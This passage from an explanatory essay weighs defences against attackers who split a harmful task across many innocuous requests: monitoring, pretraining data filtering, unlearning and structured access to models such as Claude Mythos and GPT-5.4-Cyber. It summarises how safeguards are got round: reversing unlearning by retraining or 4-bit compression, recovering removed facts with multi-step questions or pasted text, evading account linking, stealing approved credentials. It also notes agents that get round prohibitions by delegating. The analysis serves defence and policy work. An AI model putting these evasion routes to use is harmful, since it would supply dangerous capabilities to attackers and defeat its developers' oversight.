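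### Who should add up the pieces?

One position is that the model should act on the evidence of intent it can see and leave the rest to the system around it. OpenAI largely took this position in 2025. It said spam and scams are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because the harm depends on how people later use the text, and wrote that such violations "are primarily addressed at a system level". It also left the misuse of translated material to blocking and monitoring, since the model "will often not have sufficient context at its disposal". Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules or get round the safeguards can lose access.

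The surrounding system has account records, and often payment details and the timing of requests, that the model normally lacks. The system can respond to weak evidence by watching an account more closely, while the model can do little except answer, answer less fully or refuse. People can also predict a model's answers more easily if those answers don't depend on unstated inferences about them.

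Weighing benefits to strangers against harm to others also raises a question of legitimacy. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Weighing benefits against harms in this way comes close to that. Developers have to do some of this weighing anyway, but they can do it in advance and publish the resulting rules.

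The best objection to relying on the surrounding system is that it may not be able to connect the requests either. Sun and colleagues showed that a service that can't link an attacker's accounts, or distinguish them from those of honest new users, can strengthen its protection only by blocking more honest requests. Even a service that can link the accounts may do so only after the attacker has the last answer. If the model recognised a plan but left it to a monitor, there might be no other chance to stop the attack in time.

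The opposing position is that models with memory and long agent sessions should themselves consider what a series of requests adds up to. An agent that has worked on a project for hours has the files, the instructions and its own earlier steps in context, so it can stop before the harmful step. Most of the agents in DecompBench refused harmful tasks when they were given them whole. If the provider's own model leads a team of agents, it may write the subtasks, so it has the full plan while each of the others has only a piece. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction that models should not get round prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out handing parts of a forbidden task to other agents.

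Models already have to combine clues in other settings. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope. The model was supposed to respond with concern for the user's safety instead of just naming a shop. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 2026 revision, calls for models that use good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation.

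Relying on the model is difficult because the attacker often controls what it sees. Liao and colleagues point out that separate sessions leave no shared history to judge. OpenAI explains in the Spec that developers who use its models through its programming interface can send any conversation they like, including replies the model never wrote. An attacker can therefore leave out the earlier requests or invent innocent ones. Even in ChatGPT, the start of a very long conversation may drop out of the model's view. A model that judged people by their accumulated requests would miss attackers who prepared for this, and it could suspect specialists who do sensitive work every day.

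The two positions are strongest in different situations, so responsibility should depend on who has the relevant information. In a long agent session, the model may be the only part of the service that can understand the project in time, and it should stop when the session record makes a harmful goal likely. It shouldn't refuse common questions because they might be connected to sessions it can't see. If such a question seems slightly suspicious, the model could answer it and alert a monitor that can compare it with other activity. This would burden an honest user less than a refusal, as long as a weak signal led only to closer monitoring. When the requests come through accounts that nobody can connect, neither the model nor the monitor can piece the plan together, so the developer has to decide which information to withhold from everyone who hasn't shown a legitimate need for it.

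## Would removing the ability or restricting access work better?

Removing abilities or restricting access can stop some attacks that monitors miss, but only when a plan depends on something the provider can reasonably withhold from most users. Even when a provider can't tell from requests what people intend, it can limit what the answers contain or who receives them. *Capability removal* makes a model unable to help anyone with a dangerous subject. *Structured access* keeps the ability but gives it only to people who have shown a legitimate need for it.

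### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast collection of text. A developer can take a subject out of that text before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages:

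1. A simple search looks for terms from a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it judges dangerous. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this stage and removed every document that the search had caught.

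Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they rated each possible answer separately, and they did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects. The ordinary multiple-choice format can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

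O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps, while earlier protections had failed within a few hundred. The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Their fairly harmless research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

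Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model did so little better than guessing that the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also found that the filter stopped working when they added a second classifier, even though that classifier had been the most accurate on artificial test documents.

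In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. Filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

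Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous biology documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper's alternative reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. Much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject ends up there too, so labelling mistakes do less damage. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did, although it slowed training by about 6%.

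### Unlearning after training

Retraining a frontier model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, which researchers call *unlearning*. One common method, RMU, trains the model further until dangerous text produces activity resembling random noise inside the network, while other text produces the same activity as before.

Unlearning is usually easy to undo. In Shilov and colleagues' test, retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text undid RMU, while undoing their own method or strict filtering took 92 million. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), most methods disrupt general features that harmful and harmless knowledge share, and a little retraining repairs those features. The paper's more selective method withstood retraining over 30 times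 better, but only for the facts in one set of test questions, and protecting all of biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning far more. Someone with a copy of the model may not need to retrain it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing methods fail after compression to 4 bits, which people often use to run a model on cheaper hardware.

A user who can only send questions to a hosted model can't compress it, but may still be able to recover unlearned facts by asking indirect questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered these facts more easily than direct ones. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn Marie Curie's birthplace. The model may still retain the facts that the house where she was born is a museum on Freta Street, and that Freta Street is in Warsaw. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also warns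 that a user can infer a removed fact from related facts that the model has kept. Decomposition attacks are well suited to this because they already involve asking for related facts one at a time.

### When the pieces are ordinary knowledge

Removal has one clear advantage against split tasks. A model that lacks a fact lacks it in every session and for every account, so an attacker gains nothing by opening new sessions or accounts, and the provider doesn't need to know who is asking.

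It is hard to find a piece of knowledge to remove. Suppose the wheeled robot were forbidden, and a developer filtered every text about building robots out of the training data. The model would still learn about torque, batteries and sensors from texts about power tools, electric bicycles and cameras. An attacker who already has the plan needs only those facts. To stop the attack, the developer would have to remove one of them, which might also make the model less useful to people who repair drills.

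Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning has a basic limit, because a model can rebuild a harmful ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. In a small-scale training experiment by Liao and colleagues, wider models were better at recovering missing instructions from scattered facts, which supports this concern.

Programming is an even harder case because defenders and intruders need much the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering can separate the two. Barez and colleagues add that a model with no knowledge of security flaws might introduce them into the code it writes.

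An attacker can also supply missing facts in the prompt, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A decomposition attacker can easily do the same, because the attacker's model already keeps notes from earlier answers and can paste them into the next request.

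O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the missing text with a search engine gains little from a model that finds it for them. That holds for simple facts, but a frontier model may help a great deal by explaining a text that the attacker doesn't understand. To get that help, the attacker has to put the dangerous text into the request, where a classifier can catch it. Similarly, Rathi and Radford point out that a model that doesn't already know a subject has to work through it at length in its written reasoning, which gives a classifier more evidence. Removal can therefore force an attacker to send more revealing requests even when it doesn't stop the attack.

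Developers can also combine filtering with *circuit-breaking*, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, circuit-breaking kept models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract, but users of a hosted service can do this only if the provider lets them retrain its models.

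### Giving the ability to verified users

In 2022, the governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access as an alternative to releasing a model's files for anyone to download. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and people use it through an interface that controls what each person can do.

Checking users can change whether the policy view favors answering a single request. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is an attacker, an answer is worth 1 unit to an honest person, and answering an attacker adds 10,000 units of harm. The average harm is 10 units per answer, so the model should refuse. Suppose a check then accepts 95% of honest people and 2% of attackers. About one in 47,000 of the people it accepts is an attacker, so the average harm falls to about 0.2 units and the model should answer them. The model still refuses honest people who fail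 the check or never apply.

Rathi and Radford suggest that developers give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. A developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing subject, which would take fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model together with a database of the missing knowledge.

Anthropic instead offers one model with two levels of safeguards. In November 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for approved organisations. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, these organisations can get access through a cybersecurity programme, a life-sciences programme or the code-scanning product Claude Security, but an organisation that does general software work cannot. Both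 versions contain the restricted knowledge, so jailbreaking Fable could expose it, whereas jailbreaking a filtered public model would expose much less.

The cybersecurity programme grew out of two earlier ones. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, while the original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals other Claude models with fewer blocks. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that higher levels have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the life-sciences programme, which lifts restrictions on professional research and leaves all other safeguards in place.

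OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that by April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants at the highest levels can use GPT-5.4-Cyber. This version refuses less and can examine compiled software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI had announced a similar access programme for life scientists when it launched GPT-5 in 2025.

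| Programme | Who can apply | What the company requires | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Identity checks, data retention, phishing-resistant login | Watching for intrusions, responding to them, analysing malware |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Data retention, stricter identity and security checks | Testing systems by attacking them |
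| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Vetting, in a programme developed with the US government | Professional biology research with Mythos |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and companies | Identity checks, a description of the professional use | Fewer refusals, and GPT-5.4-Cyber at the highest levels |

### Answers, accounts and actions

Structured access gives an attacker without approval worse answers to some requests. Fable 5.1 passes requests about life-science research and several kinds of security work to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. This stops a split task only if the attacker needs at least one restricted piece and can't get a good enough version of it from Opus or elsewhere.

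A provider can block more pieces of a harmful task by applying broader restrictions, but more honest users then get weaker answers. Anthropic has been narrowing its restrictions. It allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways to exploit them. Partly because of this change, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. Each such relaxation also leaves an attacker with fewer pieces to find elsewhere.

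Identity checks and payment limit the number of accounts. Suppose an attack needs n answers, the service blocks a share b of attempts, and the attacker opens a new account for every attempt. If each account costs c, the average cost is

n × c / (1 − b)

An attacker who needs five answers, uses one account per attempt and has one attempt in five blocked needs 6.25 accounts on average. At 8 cents each, they cost 50 cents in total. If every account required a check costing $50, the total would be about $310. That might put off a casual attacker, but a well-funded group would hardly notice the expense, and every honest newcomer would have to pay $50.

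A reliable limit of one account per person would do more than charging for access, because it would let a monitor link each person's requests, which Sun and colleagues showed may be necessary. But people would have to identify themselves before asking a question, which may keep away users with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist's source.

Limiting the number of requests does little against a task that needs only three to thirteen. It is more useful against high-volume automated operations, such as the 2025 espionage campaign. Limiting retries after a refusal could also help. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who learned from the service's decisions to allow or block succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. But a retry limit has to apply to the person, or the attacker can continue from another account.

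A restricted tool lets customers use a model for one job without letting them ask it anything they like. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes one such tool, Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes that a person must review. An attacker could still use a list of weaknesses, so the protection also depends on customers scanning only code they are responsible for.

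### Who gets left out, and who gets in

Verification favours large organisations in the provider's home country. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only certain US organisations could use it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency gained access to the earlier Mythos 5 in September 2026 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026), three months after that model's launch. A small hospital or a foreign university may find it harder to prove that its work is legitimate. Anthropic also requires participants in its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data, which some organisations may be unable to accept.

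Excluding such institutions can make everyone less safe, because attackers look for poorly defended targets. But providers can widen access in stages, and Anthropic already accepts individual researchers for Defense Access. Outsiders also benefit when approved users fix widely used software, because the fix reaches everyone who installs the update. This applies less in biology, where a laboratory without access can't use another laboratory's approval to run its experiments.

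Structured access also gives a few companies and governments power over who can use the best tools. In June 2026, Anthropic restored selected organisations' access to Mythos after the US government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). A government with that influence could favour its own agencies or companies. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make favouritism easier to challenge, but users would still depend on the provider, which could change its terms or withdraw the model.

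Restricting access to approved users gives attackers a reason to steal those users' credentials. An API key works for anyone who has it, as the theft in Anthropic's September report showed. If a programme had 10,000 approved accounts and thieves took over one in 1,000 each year, ten attackers a year would get in without passing any check. An unauthorised group gained access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" days after its launch, according to a VKTR headline. Anthropic is requiring Defense Access users to replace API keys with phishing-resistant logins by 15 December 2026.

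Better logins don't stop an approved user who means harm. OpenAI says in its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect the checks to prevent all potential misuse. Approved users are still easier to trace, because the provider knows who they are and can link their requests. Limited permissions also help. A biologist in Anthropic's life-sciences programme still faces the cybersecurity safeguards, so a plan that needs restricted help in both fields requires two approvals. These measures are weakest against an experienced insider with a plausible job, who can probably combine the answers better than most attackers.

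### Models that anyone can download

The most serious objection to both approaches is that attackers can download capable open-weight models, whose developers have published the files. If such a model can supply the missing piece, restricting a frontier model adds little protection. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that attackers can narrow the gap further by training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers. Once a developer has released the files, nobody can recall the copies, and identity checks and request limits no longer apply.

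Filtering is the main exception, because it happens before anyone downloads the model. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that leading companies reveal so little about pretraining that outsiders can't tell how much filtering they do. A single capable, unfiltered release would also give attackers an alternative. Requiring every developer to filter would reduce that risk. But open models have legitimate uses in research and spread power more widely, and filtering would remove some knowledge that honest users need.

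Even if open models catch up, restricting a frontier model can give defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable one, and a fixed weakness stays fixed on every machine that installs the update. A delay is less useful in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software, and preparations such as vaccines and better DNA screening may take longer than the six-to-twelve-month delay that O'Brien and colleagues estimated.
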